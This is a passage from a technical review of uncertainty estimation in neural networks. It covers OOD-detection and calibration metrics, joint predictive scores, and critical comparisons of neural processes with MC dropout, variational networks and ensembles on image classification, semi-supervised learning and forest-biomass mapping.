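An OOD detector gives each input an uncertainty score $s$ and flags the inputs with high scores. The AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input $x'$ scores higher than a random in-distribution input $x$:

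$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x') > s(x)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(x') = s(x)\big).$$

If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar input scores higher in six of the nine pairs. The AUROC is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random score.

The score is usually predictive entropy or mutual information. With class probabilities $q_m$ from $M$ draws of a network and their average $\bar q$, these are

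$$H(\bar q) = -\sum_k \bar q_k\log\bar q_k, \qquad \mathrm{MI} = H(\bar q) - \frac1M\sum_m H(q_m).$$

Entropy measures total uncertainty, and mutual information measures disagreement between draws. If two draws both give a class a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is the same but the mutual information is 0.37. Ranking images by entropy can therefore put a familiar but ambiguous image above an unfamiliar one, while ranking them by mutual information misses unfamiliar images on which all draws agree.

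The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a two-class problem where the score is entropy, pushing every probability towards 0 or 1 can ruin calibration without changing that order, so the AUROC stays the same. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of in-distribution ones raises about 110 false alarms for each correct one.

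Calibration can only be measured on inputs that have a correct label. Suppose a digit classifier is given photographs of shoes and blurred digits. High entropy is desirable on the shoes because no digit is correct, but a classifier that achieves it might still be right only 60% of the time on blurred digits where its confidence is 95%. Another classifier could be calibrated on the blurred digits and still label every shoe a 7 with high confidence. Grefsrud and colleagues' artificial datasets separated calibration from OOD detection in much the same way. They also note that overall calibration measures mostly reflect the in-distribution points, so a few badly handled outliers hardly affect them.

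Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible OOD score is the ratio of the two input densities, $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which does not involve the labels. Counting corrupted photographs of familiar classes as OOD inputs is therefore unwise. A robust classifier that still recognises them with justified confidence gets a lower AUROC than a fragile one.

### Errors that occur together

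All the measures so far evaluate predictions one point at a time, so they cannot show whether a model predicts correlated or independent errors across points.

In the earlier seed example, each pot has a 0.6 chance of sprouting, the average of 0.8 for a healthy batch and 0.4 for an old one. Suppose 80 of 100 seeds sprout. A model that accounts for the shared batch and one that treats pots as independent have the same average NLL when each pot is scored separately. But the joint log-likelihood of all 100 results is −50.7 under the first model and −59.2 under the second.

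A joint predictive score measures this difference. With $M$ draws of the weights, masks or global latent variable, the joint log-likelihood of a batch of test points is approximately

$$\log\Big[\frac1M\sum_m\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t,\theta_m)\Big].$$

The same draw has to apply to the whole batch, as with totals and averages. With few draws, the estimate is too low on average. For latent neural processes, this estimate is the direct training objective computed on test data.

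Joint scores can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) explains. If an image is itself ambiguous, the next person's label remains uncertain even after one person has labeled it, but if the model only lacks data, the first label helps predict the second.

Random batches often fail to test dependence. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a large bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. A model that treats all tosses as fair and independent never learns from results. It still gets a nearly optimal joint score when each toss uses a randomly chosen coin, because the same coin rarely comes up twice. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not separate the correct model from one that always predicts one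 half by a factor of two.

Osband and colleagues' solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills a batch by drawing repeatedly from those two. Batches of ten were then enough. A single repeated input would not work, because a model that wrongly gives all coins the same unknown bias would score perfectly. Using two inputs is a heuristic, and they acknowledge that some models could do well on two inputs and badly on larger sets. Real datasets with one label per input complicate the method, because repeating an input also repeats its label.

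The choice of score can affect whether methods appear to differ. On the artificial classification problems of *The Neural Testbed* (2021), methods differed clearly on joint predictions of ten labels. On real datasets, Osband and colleagues found that tuned methods performed similarly on single-point predictions but differed significantly on joint predictions.

### Testing model uncertainty against repeated human labels

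Paplhám and colleagues examine whether the usual tests of model uncertainty identify the same methods as good. Their reference is regret, the expected loss of a model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. Under log loss, regret is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the second part of the expected NLL. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected value of this regret, so it is reasonable to test whether an uncertainty score can be used to identify inputs with high regret.

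Computing regret requires the true probabilities $p$, which ordinary datasets lack, so the study uses labels that several people gave the same image. CIFAR-10H has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The study also uses APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several guesses of each person's age, and eight collections from the DCIC suite, on subjects such as plankton and tree species.

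The main test rejects inputs in order of estimated model uncertainty and plots the average regret of the remaining inputs at each stage. The area under this curve, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random, measures how good the ordering is. The study compares this test with OOD detection and with active learning, in which the uncertainty estimates are used to choose which images to label next.

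The table gives ranks among 14 methods, or 15 for DCIC, with the regret area in brackets. The regret columns use log loss for the classification datasets and absolute error for age prediction. The OOD images come from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes.

| Method | Regret, CIFAR-10H | OOD detection, CIFAR-10 | Active learning, CIFAR-10 | Regret, DCIC average | Regret, APPA-REAL |
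|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | 4 (0.375) | 9 | 14 | 2 (0.511) | 3 (0.526) |
| Deep ensemble | 8 (0.478) | 1 | 1 | 3 (0.513) | 11 (0.731) |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 10 (0.540) | 8 | 5 | 9 (0.552) | 5 (0.567) |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 12 (0.557) | 7 | 6 | 8 (0.552) | 2 (0.486) |

On CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble ranked first at detecting similar OOD images and in active learning, but eighth at detecting its own regret. The variational network ranked last in active learning but fourth on regret. Across all 14 methods, the regret ranking correlated at 0.18 with both the OOD and the active-learning rankings. Random variation between training runs does not explain these low correlations, since two runs of the regret test correlated at 0.93.

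A method can produce a good ordering without making good predictions. On CIFAR-10H, the variational network had the lowest accuracy of all the methods, 89.1%, and the ensemble had the highest, 95.9%. The scaling removes differences in the predictions themselves. Without it, the ensemble had a lower regret area than the variational network (0.136 against 0.175). Someone choosing a complete system for these images would still prefer the ensemble.

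The results also cast doubt on whether the methods separate model uncertainty from data uncertainty. For 13 of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, including all four in the table, the estimate of data uncertainty ranked images by log-loss regret better than the estimate of model uncertainty did. The two estimates were usually strongly correlated.

The human labels used as the reference only approximate the true probabilities, so a network that recognises a blurry frog better than people do gets a high regret. Regret also includes errors from a poor architecture or incomplete training, which more data may not fix. On CIFAR-10 and DCIC, the dropout network with rate 0.1 had dropout only before its last layer, and this dropout was added after training. On APPA-REAL, the methods trained only a small network on top of fixed image features, which may have limited how much the ensemble members' predictions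 could differ. The study measured regret only on ordinary test images and included no neural process, so it does not establish how neural processes, Bayesian neural networks and MC dropout compare under distribution shift.

### A minimum set of measures

For classification, a comparison should report accuracy, NLL and ECE separately for the original test set and each shifted one. It should use equal-mass bins for ECE, and report the number of points per bin and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get. A model that always predicts the class frequencies is a useful baseline. If the application has to reject OOD inputs, the comparison should also report AUROC for each named OOD source, because an average over easy and hard sources can hide a failure on the hard ones.

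A regression evaluation needs at least root mean squared error, NLL, coverage at two levels such as 68% and 95% with the average interval width, and the root mean square of the standardised errors. Each metric also needs separate values for inputs near the training data, in gaps within it and beyond its range, because opposite faults cancel in an overall average. In either setting, decisions about totals, whole curves or which data to collect next also require a joint log-likelihood.

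## Comparisons on image classification

Most published comparisons between neural processes and other uncertainty methods involve classifying small photographs. In the broadest, Louizos and colleagues (2019) tested the Functional Neural Process (FNP) and its variant FNP+ against a plain network, MC dropout, a variational network and a standard neural process. They implemented the baselines themselves and built all six models on the same convolutional layers.

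### Six models on digits and photographs

Louizos and colleagues trained every model on MNIST with two convolutional layers and on CIFAR-10 with six. For each prediction, the stochastic models averaged over 100 random draws. At test time, the neural process and both FNPs used the same 300 training images as their context or reference set.

To test OOD detection, they ranked familiar and unfamiliar images by predictive entropy. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images came from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Tiny ImageNet (small everyday photographs), iSUN (scenes) and two kinds of random noise. The table gives AUROC in percent, and its last column excludes the random noise.

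| Model | MNIST error (%) | MNIST AUROC | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 AUROC, all five sources | CIFAR-10 AUROC, photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.6 | 99.5 | 6.9 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| MC dropout | 0.5 | 99.1 | 7.0 | 85.4 | 92.5 |
| Variational network | 0.6 | 99.6 | 6.4 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| Neural process | 0.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| FNP | 0.7 | 99.8 | 7.2 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
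| FNP+ | 0.7 | 99.9 | 7.2 | 94.9 | 92.8 |

MNIST is too easy to show differences between the models. On CIFAR-10, FNP+ ranks first in the published averages and MC dropout ranks last by a wide margin, but this order depends on the noise images. The plain network made more confident predictions on Gaussian noise than on real test photographs, with an average entropy of 0.01 against 0.05. The AUROC on Gaussian noise was 72.3 for the plain network, 72.1 for MC dropout and 96.9 for the variational network. On uniform noise, the plain network scored 98.4 and MC dropout only 77.3.

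Without the noise images, MC dropout scores half a point below the plain network, and the variational network drops from second place to fifth. The standard neural process is last, 2.7 points below the plain network. The results on photographs are more relevant for most uses, because cameras rarely produce pure noise and checking whether neighbouring pixels are similar would detect it.

Louizos and colleagues also repeated the FNP experiments with five random reference sets. Averaged over these runs, the FNP scores 92.8 across all five sources and FNP+ scores 92.9, both below the variational network's 94.0. On photographs alone, the FNP scores 93.6 and FNP+ scores 92.6, so the FNP's lead over the plain network shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6. The baselines have only one result each. The error margins beside the published averages describe the spread between OOD sources, so they don't show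 how much a baseline's score would vary if it were retrained.

The tuning also favoured the new models slightly. Louizos and colleagues chose the size of the reference set by testing the neural process and the FNPs on MNIST and notMNIST, a set of letters also used in the final evaluation. They describe no similar search for the dropout rate. On CIFAR-10, the variational network had random weights only in the layers where the dropout network used dropout, so the experiment provides little evidence about a fully variational network.

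### What the entropies imply about calibration

The study reports no ECE or NLL, but its average entropies limit how well calibrated the models can be. If a classifier gives its top class probability $c$, the entropy of its prediction, in natural logarithms, satisfies

$$H(q) \ge 2\log 2\,(1-c) \approx 1.39\,(1-c).$$

A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. MC dropout had an accuracy of 93.0% on the CIFAR-10 test images, so if it were calibrated, its average entropy would be at least 0.097. The measured average entropy was 0.06, which implies an average confidence of at least 95.7%. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 2.7 percentage points.

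The same calculation gives a minimum ECE of 3.3 points for the plain network, 3.2 for the neural process, 2.1 for the variational network and 1.4 for FNP+. Rounding in the published entropies could lower these figures by up to 0.4 points. Only the FNP, with an average entropy of 0.18, could have been perfectly calibrated, although the bound does not prove that it was. So five of the six models were overconfident even on familiar photographs, regardless of their AUROC.

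### Fixed and random reference sets

A standard neural process trains with a new random context set at every step, while the FNP keeps one reference set throughout. Louizos and colleagues swapped the two arrangements to test whether this difference explained the gap in OOD detection. They conclude that a fixed set hurts the neural process.

Their numbers support this only on MNIST, where the average AUROC fell from 99.7 to 99.5. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 90.1 to 91.4, improving on four of the five sources, and on photographs alone it rose from 90.3 to 91.9. Giving FNP+ a random reference set changed its CIFAR-10 average by only 0.1 points.

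The neural process had little to gain from its context in either arrangement, since all of its context sets came from one training collection.

### A neural process without its context set

Kandemir and colleagues compared the Evidential Turing Process with a variational network, evidential deep learning and a neural process that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. They trained each model ten times on film reviews (IMDB) and four image datasets (Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They did not test MC dropout.

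The neural process had no context set at test time. For every input, the model drew its global variable from the same narrow distribution centred on 1. The comparison therefore tests a neural process without the information it learned to use.

Each cell in the table gives the error, ECE and AUROC, all in percent.

| Dataset | Variational network | Evidential deep learning | Neural process without context | Evidential Turing Process |
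|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 16.4 / 14.4 / 60.9 | 38.3 / 41.1 / 55.1 | 50.0 / 0.8 / 53.7 | 15.8 / 3.1 / 59.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.9 / 6.7 / 75.9 | 8.6 / 3.7 / 77.5 | 7.9 / 6.0 / 88.9 | 7.9 / 2.6 / 90.0 |
| SVHN | 7.9 / 6.5 / 86.2 | 7.3 / 4.0 / 90.9 | 6.7 / 10.7 / 92.4 | 6.9 / 2.6 / 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.3 / 5.5 / 84.1 | 18.5 / 9.0 / 79.2 | 14.8 / 7.2 / 81.4 | 15.3 / 2.7 / 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.2 / 15.2 / 97.2 | 45.2 / 5.3 / 89.6 | 39.0 / 39.7 / 100.0 | 29.2 / 6.6 / 99.6 |

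The Evidential Turing Process had the lowest NLL on all five datasets and the lowest ECE on three. It was the best OOD detector only on Fashion-MNIST. Kandemir and colleagues describe it as the only method among the top performers on every score, but they count results as tied if they overlap within three standard deviations. On SVHN, its AUROC was 90.0 and the neural process's was 92.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. These results only just overlap under that rule, but with ten runs each, a difference of 2.4 points is far larger than chance would produce.

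On IMDB, the neural process has the lowest ECE in the row, but its predictions are useless. It is wrong half the time on a two-class problem, and its NLL of 0.69 is ln 2, the score for always assigning each class a probability of 50%. Its ECE is low because its confidence and accuracy are both 50%.

The CIFAR-100 result is almost the reverse, with very poor calibration and perfect OOD detection. If a classifier is overconfident everywhere, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot go above 100%. The ECE is 39.7% and the error rate is 39.0%, so the network must have been underconfident on at least some images. If it was underconfident on all of them, it gave its chosen class a probability of about 21% on average while being right 61% of the time. An AUROC of 100 is still possible if the predictions on OOD images were even flatter.

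That AUROC is suspiciously high, though. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, whose everyday photographs resemble those in CIFAR-100, and even the variational network scored 97.2. The best method in Venkataramanan and Denzler's experiments scored 80.1 on the same pair of collections. They used a different detection score, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Resizing or normalising the two collections differently could explain it, since a network can detect such a difference without recognising what is in the pictures.

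### Corrupted photographs

Kandemir and colleagues also measured calibration on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five severity levels. On images of clothing and house numbers, the Evidential Turing Process had the lowest ECE at every level. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. Each cell below gives the error and ECE in percent, averaged over the corruptions.

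| Severity | Variational network | Evidential deep learning | Neural process without context | Evidential Turing Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 / 5.5 | 18.5 / 9.0 | 14.8 / 7.2 | 15.3 / 2.7 |
| 1 | 21.9 / 7.6 | 25.1 / 10.4 | 35.9 / 4.3 | 21.9 / 3.6 |
| 3 | 30.0 / 12.3 | 32.6 / 9.8 | 44.8 / 7.0 | 29.8 / 6.8 |
| 5 | 42.4 / 21.0 | 43.9 / 9.5 | 54.6 / 12.5 | 42.1 / 14.1 |

The variational network and the Evidential Turing Process make almost the same number of mistakes at each corruption level, so comparing their calibration is fair. The Evidential Turing Process is better calibrated throughout, but its ECE, which is low on the original test set, grows fivefold under the worst corruptions.

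Evidential deep learning has an ECE of about 10% at every severity, which is the lowest of any method at the highest severity. The model may have been underconfident on clean images, so its confidence came closer to its accuracy as errors increased. The published averages can't confirm this because they don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The neural process's results on CIFAR-10 are anomalous. Its error rises 21 points, from 14.8% on clean images to 35.9% at the mildest severity, while the other three models' errors rise by about 7. Yet its ECE falls from 7.2% to 4.3%. On corrupted clothing and house numbers, its error stays within about a point of the other models' errors. The clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 results may come from different training runs or settings, so it would be unwise to cite them as evidence of how neural processes respond to corruption.

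### Choosing which unlabelled images to trust

MC dropout and a neural process have been compared directly in semi-supervised learning, where only a few training images have labels. The network predicts labels for the other images, keeps the predictions that look reliable and trains on them as if they were correct. *NP-Match* (Wang, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural process to estimate the uncertainty for this selection. On the CIFAR datasets and STL-10, another set of small photographs, an unlabelled image was selected only if its prediction had a confidence above 0.95 and an entropy below 0.4.

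The rival system, UPS, estimates uncertainty with MC dropout. Wang and colleagues re-implemented it with the strong image augmentations and the schedule for accepting predicted labels used in their own system, which removed two large advantages their system would have had over the original UPS.

Other differences remain. NP-Match adds several small networks after the convolutional layers, and it stores summaries of earlier training images in a memory, which replaces the context set at test time. It also replaces the KL term in the neural process objective. The ordinary term pulls together the distributions of $z$ computed from the context set and from the targets. Many of the targets have predicted labels, some of them wrong, so the new term pulls both distributions towards an intermediate one,

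$$G \propto q(z\mid C)^{1-\alpha}\,q(z\mid T)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{u_C}{u_C+u_T},$$

where $u_C$ and $u_T$ are the average uncertainties of the predictions for the context and target images. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, then $\alpha$ is 0.75, and $G$ lies closer to the distribution from the targets.

The table gives test errors in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Labelled images | MC dropout (UPS) | Neural process, KL term | Neural process, new term |
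|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 5.26 | 5.32 | 4.91 |
| | 250 | 5.11 | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| | 4,000 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 41.07 | 39.15 | 38.91 |
| | 2,500 | 27.14 | 26.48 | 26.03 |
| | 10,000 | 21.97 | 21.51 | 21.22 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 30.82 | 14.67 | 14.20 |
| | 250 | 9.77 | 9.92 | 9.51 |
| | 1,000 | 6.02 | 6.21 | 5.59 |

With the new term, the neural process has a lower error than MC dropout in all nine settings. With the ordinary KL term, it has a higher error in five of them. Its consistent advantage therefore depends on a term that most neural processes do not use. The new term may help partly because it penalizes differences between the two distributions less strongly. For Gaussians with equal variances, it equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the KL divergence, so it is at most a quarter as large.

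The advantage over MC dropout is large only on STL-10 with 40 labels, where the choice of term makes little difference. With 250 or 1,000 labels, it falls below half a point. No experiment isolates the cause of the gap at 40 labels. The unlabelled part of STL-10 contains images from outside the ten classes, which should favour a method that rejects unfamiliar images well, but the same unlabelled images are used with 250 and 1,000 labels.

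MC dropout may also be a weak baseline for this task. FlexMatch, which has the same label-acceptance schedule but no separate uncertainty estimate, had lower error than UPS in all nine settings. On ImageNet with 100 labels per class, Wang and colleagues ran each system once and found errors of 42.7% for UPS, 41.8% for NP-Match and 41.9% for FlexMatch.

### Calibration and running time of NP-Match

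Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty calibration error (UCE) in six settings, and the neural process had a lower UCE than MC dropout in five of them. The largest difference was on STL-10 with 40 labels, where UCE was 12.5% for the neural process and 17.2% for MC dropout. The other differences were all less than one percentage point, including on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where MC dropout had the lower UCE (5.82% against 5.89%).

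These figures are weak evidence of better calibration, because an overconfident model can get a good UCE. The two systems also had very different error rates on STL-10 with 40 labels. The study reports no ECE or NLL that could show which system is better calibrated.

NP-Match has a clearer advantage in running time. It runs the convolutional network once to average ten predictions and reruns only the small networks that follow it, while UPS reruns the whole network with new dropout masks. UPS's running time therefore rose quickly with the number of predictions, and the gap widened with a larger network. An MC dropout network with dropout only in its last layers could save time in the same way.

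### Swapping the two methods in the same system

In a longer paper also called *NP-Match*, Wang, Hu and Lukasiewicz (2023) put each method into systems built by others, which comes closer to a like-for-like test. The first system, DASO, handles datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. The table gives its percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 in four settings. In the first two, the labelled and unlabelled images have the same class imbalance. In the last two, the labelled images are imbalanced, while the unlabelled images are either balanced or have the opposite imbalance.

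| Setting | DASO alone | With MC dropout | With a neural process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same imbalance, ratio 100 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Same imbalance, ratio 150 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Unlabelled classes equal | 86.6 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Unlabelled imbalance reversed | 71.0 | 70.6 | 73.9 |

These four settings have at most 500 labelled images per class. Across all 16 settings, including CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the neural process beat MC dropout in 13, usually by about a point or less. The largest gain, 3.3 points, came with the reversed imbalance, a kind of distribution shift that affects only class frequencies.

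DASO with MC dropout was less accurate than DASO alone in all 16 settings. DASO with the neural process was more accurate in nine and less accurate in seven, so selecting images by the neural process's uncertainty did not reliably help either. The paper prints the scores for DASO alone with less precision, so Wang and colleagues may have taken them from an earlier publication. If so, small differences in implementation could account for some of the gaps.

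Adding another correction for rare classes widened the neural process's lead. On CIFAR-10 with matching imbalance, the neural process then beat MC dropout by 1.6 to 3.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the difference stayed below one point, and MC dropout was slightly ahead in two of the four settings.

In the second test, Wang and colleagues trained the system on chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases, but gave it only 20% of the labels. They then measured the AUROC for detecting each disease. The mean AUROC was 80.6% for the original system, 80.5% with MC dropout and 81.0% with a neural process. The neural process was better than MC dropout for nine of the 14 diseases. More than half of its lead in the mean came from hernia, where it scored 89.1% against 85.1% for MC dropout.

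### A neural process that preserves distances

Venkataramanan and Denzler tested the Distance-informed Neural Process on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared it with a plain network and several other neural processes, but not with MC dropout or a variational network. All the models used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers. They scored OOD detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test as well as on how the images are ranked. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over ten runs.

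| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | AUPR, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.1 | 0.032 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| Conditional neural process | 89.7 | 0.034 | 89.7 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| Latent neural process | 90.9 | 0.025 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Attentive neural process | 90.4 | 0.020 | 93.7 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Distance-informed Neural Process | 92.0 | 0.011 | 97.1 | 90.6 | 90.0 |

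On CIFAR-100, the Distance-informed Neural Process again had the lowest ECE, 0.082 compared with 0.136 for the plain network, and the best detection scores. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the plain network's (69.3% against 70.0%). On CIFAR-10, it took 6.7 milliseconds to make a prediction, about twice as long as the plain network but less time than the attentive neural process.

The distance-preserving penalty accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, since the model without it (ECE 0.042) was less well calibrated than the plain network. Spectral regularisation, which limits only the largest singular value of each layer, already reduced the ECE to 0.015. Such penalties do not require latent variables, so a plain network with the same penalty would have been the most informative baseline. The latent variables and attention may matter more for OOD detection. With CIFAR-100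 as the OOD dataset, the AUPR was 81.0 for the plain network, 87.9 for the new model without the penalty and 90.6 with it.

Venkataramanan and Denzler tested different strengths and limits for the penalty on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same pair of datasets used in the main comparison. Raising the lower limit on singular values from 0.1 to 0.8, for example, increased the ECE from 0.011 to 0.027. The chosen values may therefore fit this pair better than they would fit a new one.

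### The regression results

The same model's results on regression were more mixed. On curves from Gaussian processes with three different kernels, it had the highest log-likelihood by a clear margin (for example, 0.635 on periodic curves, against 0.457 for the attentive neural process). Differences in calibration error were mostly smaller than the variation between runs, and with one of the kernels the attentive neural process had the lower error (0.078 against 0.083).

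Venkataramanan and Denzler also trained the models on simulated predator and prey populations and tested them on historical records of hares and lynxes from Hudson's Bay. The log-likelihood of the Distance-informed Neural Process fell from 1.71 on simulated data to −2.97 on the real records. That of the attentive version fell from 1.59 to −5.00, and that of the latent neural process from 1.38 to −5.29. The new model did best on the real records, but its drop of 4.7 still means that the probability density it gave to the observations fell by a factor of about 100.

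The last three datasets describe a robot arm, river water and a supply chain. Venkataramanan and Denzler scaled each variable to a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of about 1. On the robot arm data, the Distance-informed Neural Process had an error of 0.886, compared with 1.093 for the latent neural process and 0.998 for a Gaussian process. The lowest errors on the river and supply-chain data were 0.692 and 0.887.

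The models explained little of the variation in the outputs, and two of them did no better than predicting the average on the robot arm dataset. The Distance-informed Neural Process had the lowest calibration error on all three datasets (between 0.083 and 0.088), but a model can easily achieve good calibration by predicting values near the average with wide error bars. The models saw 30 context points at test time. The comparison includes no ordinary regression network trained on all the rows, so it cannot show whether a neural process was a sensible choice for these data.

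### Choosing a context memory

Classification tasks usually have no natural context set, and the studies above handle this differently. Louizos and colleagues kept 300 random training images, Kandemir and colleagues gave their neural process no context, and NP-Match stored recent training examples. Jung, Zhao and colleagues found in *Beyond Unimodal* that a memory of recent examples worked only slightly better than a random selection.

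The Multimodal Neural Process classifies inputs that combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and a written report. Its memory holds the same number of training examples for each class. After each minibatch, the model replaces the stored example that received the least attention with the example that was hardest to classify.

They also observed that ordinary dot-product attention can put a large weight on a few context points even when the target is far from all of them, which leads to overconfident predictions. Their replacement computes a similarity that falls to zero with distance, then scales the weights to sum to one. When the target is far from every context point, all the similarities are near zero, so the weights become nearly equal, for instance about 1% each for 100 context points. This should push the prediction towards a mixture of all the classes. In the Distance-informed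 Neural Process, by contrast, the nearest context points keep most of the weight at any distance.

Jung and colleagues report the best accuracy, calibration, robustness to noise and OOD detection on seven datasets. They also report that their method computes up to five times faster than the previous leading method, a Gaussian process classifier, so the speed comparison does not apply to MC dropout.

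### Where the studies agree and disagree

Each of the classification studies in the table leaves out at least one of the main baselines, and none includes a deep ensemble.

| Study | MC dropout | Variational network | Neural process | Deep ensemble | Main networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | LeNet-5, VGG-style |
| Kandemir and colleagues | No | Yes | Without context | No | LeNet-5, ResNet-18 |
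| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Wide ResNet, ResNet-50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No | DenseNet-169 for X-rays |
| Venkataramanan and Denzler | No | No | Yes | No | VGG-16 |

The studies disagree on whether a standard neural process detects unfamiliar photographs better than a plain network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one, Louizos and colleagues measured 89.8 for the neural process and 92.7 for the plain network, while Venkataramanan and Denzler measured 86.5 and 74.7.

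The two papers differ in their ordinary networks as well as their detection scores. Louizos and colleagues' network was about nine times as uncertain on house numbers as on its own test images (an average entropy of 0.44 against 0.05). Venkataramanan and Denzler's was barely more uncertain (0.134 against 0.122), although both networks classified CIFAR-10 with similar accuracy. Any method looks better at OOD detection when compared with a network like the second, so it is hard to judge how much a neural process improves on ordinary training without checking how the ordinary network performs in other papers.

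More consistently, models with local latent variables did better than standard neural processes. The FNP, the Evidential Turing Process and the Distance-informed Neural Process each improved on the standard version in most tests of calibration or OOD detection. However, each result comes from the researchers who proposed the model, and each model also changed something else, such as the attention, the context memory or a penalty on the weights. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for these particular designs than for local latent variables in general.

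The neural process generally outperforms MC dropout in semi-supervised learning, mostly by small margins, but does worse overall in Louizos and colleagues' OOD tests on photographs. No study covered here compares the ECE or NLL of a context-using neural process with that of MC dropout or a variational network.

All of these experiments use old networks. LeNet-5 dates from 1998, VGG from 2014, and the ResNet and DenseNet designs from 2015 and 2016. The 2025 study of the Distance-informed Neural Process still uses VGG-16. None of the five studies in the table uses a vision transformer, the usual basis of large image models today. Most of the photographs are also only 32 pixels wide. Many of the differences between methods are only one or two points, and some reverse between studies, so they are a poor basis for predicting which method would work best on a current model.

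## Comparisons on regression and spatial data

Mapping suits neural processes better than image classification does, because each part of a map can serve as a separate task with its own context set. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, Young and Keshav (2026) used an attentive neural process to map forest biomass, the mass of vegetation above ground per hectare. They compared it with MC dropout, deep ensembles and the tree-based methods used to make many existing biomass maps.

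### Forest biomass from scattered laser measurements

NASA's GEDI instrument, on the International Space Station, estimates biomass with laser pulses that each cover a spot about 25 metres wide. The spots lie along tracks roughly 600 metres apart, so a complete map requires estimates for the ground between them. The models predict the logarithm of the biomass at each location from its coordinates and a numerical summary of satellite images of the surrounding 30 by 30 metres.

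Young and Keshav divided each region into tiles about 11 km wide and treated each tile as one task for the neural process. At each training step, a random 30% to 70% of the tile's laser spots form the context set, and the rest are the targets. For testing, they set aside 15% of the tiles and removed the neighbouring tiles from the training data. Nearby forests resemble each other, so without this buffer every method would look better than it is.

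The main region is Guaviare, a partly deforested area of Colombia with 92 tiles and about 1,570 spots per tile. The table gives averages over ten random seeds, each with its own test tiles. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in log biomass that the predictions explain. The ideal values for the last three columns are 1, 68.3% and 95.4%.

| Method | Error bars include noise | $R^2$ | Spread of standardised errors | Coverage, 1 s.d. (%) | Coverage, 2 s.d. (%) |
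|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive neural process | Yes | 0.747 | 1.00 | 79.1 | 94.1 |
| XGBoost, quantiles | Yes | 0.737 | 1.41 | 65.2 | 90.0 |
| Deep ensemble, noise output | Yes | 0.734 | 1.76 | 71.4 | 90.5 |
| Regression kriging | Yes | 0.723 | 0.98 | 79.4 | 94.1 |
| Quantile random forest | Yes | 0.688 | 1.14 | 77.2 | 91.4 |
| MC dropout | No | 0.735 | 4.14 | 26.1 | 53.0 |
| Random forest | No | 0.724 | 6.96 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
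| Deep ensemble, no noise output | No | 0.712 | 10.26 | 41.8 | 69.8 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and this study uses the spread between the trees' predictions as error bars. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and here it also predicts quantiles of the biomass. Regression kriging adds a Gaussian process to a random forest to model the random forest's remaining errors.

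### Error bars without a noise term

The methods differ little in accuracy. Their calibration depends mostly on whether the error bars include observation noise. Between 65% and 79% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation for the five methods that include it, compared with at most 42% for the three that leave it out.

Young and Keshav calculated the MC dropout error bars from the spread of 100 passes and do not describe a model output for noise. The spread alone omits the noise variance in Gal and Ghahramani's formula, but the test uses total prediction errors, which include measurement noise and differences between forests that look alike from above.

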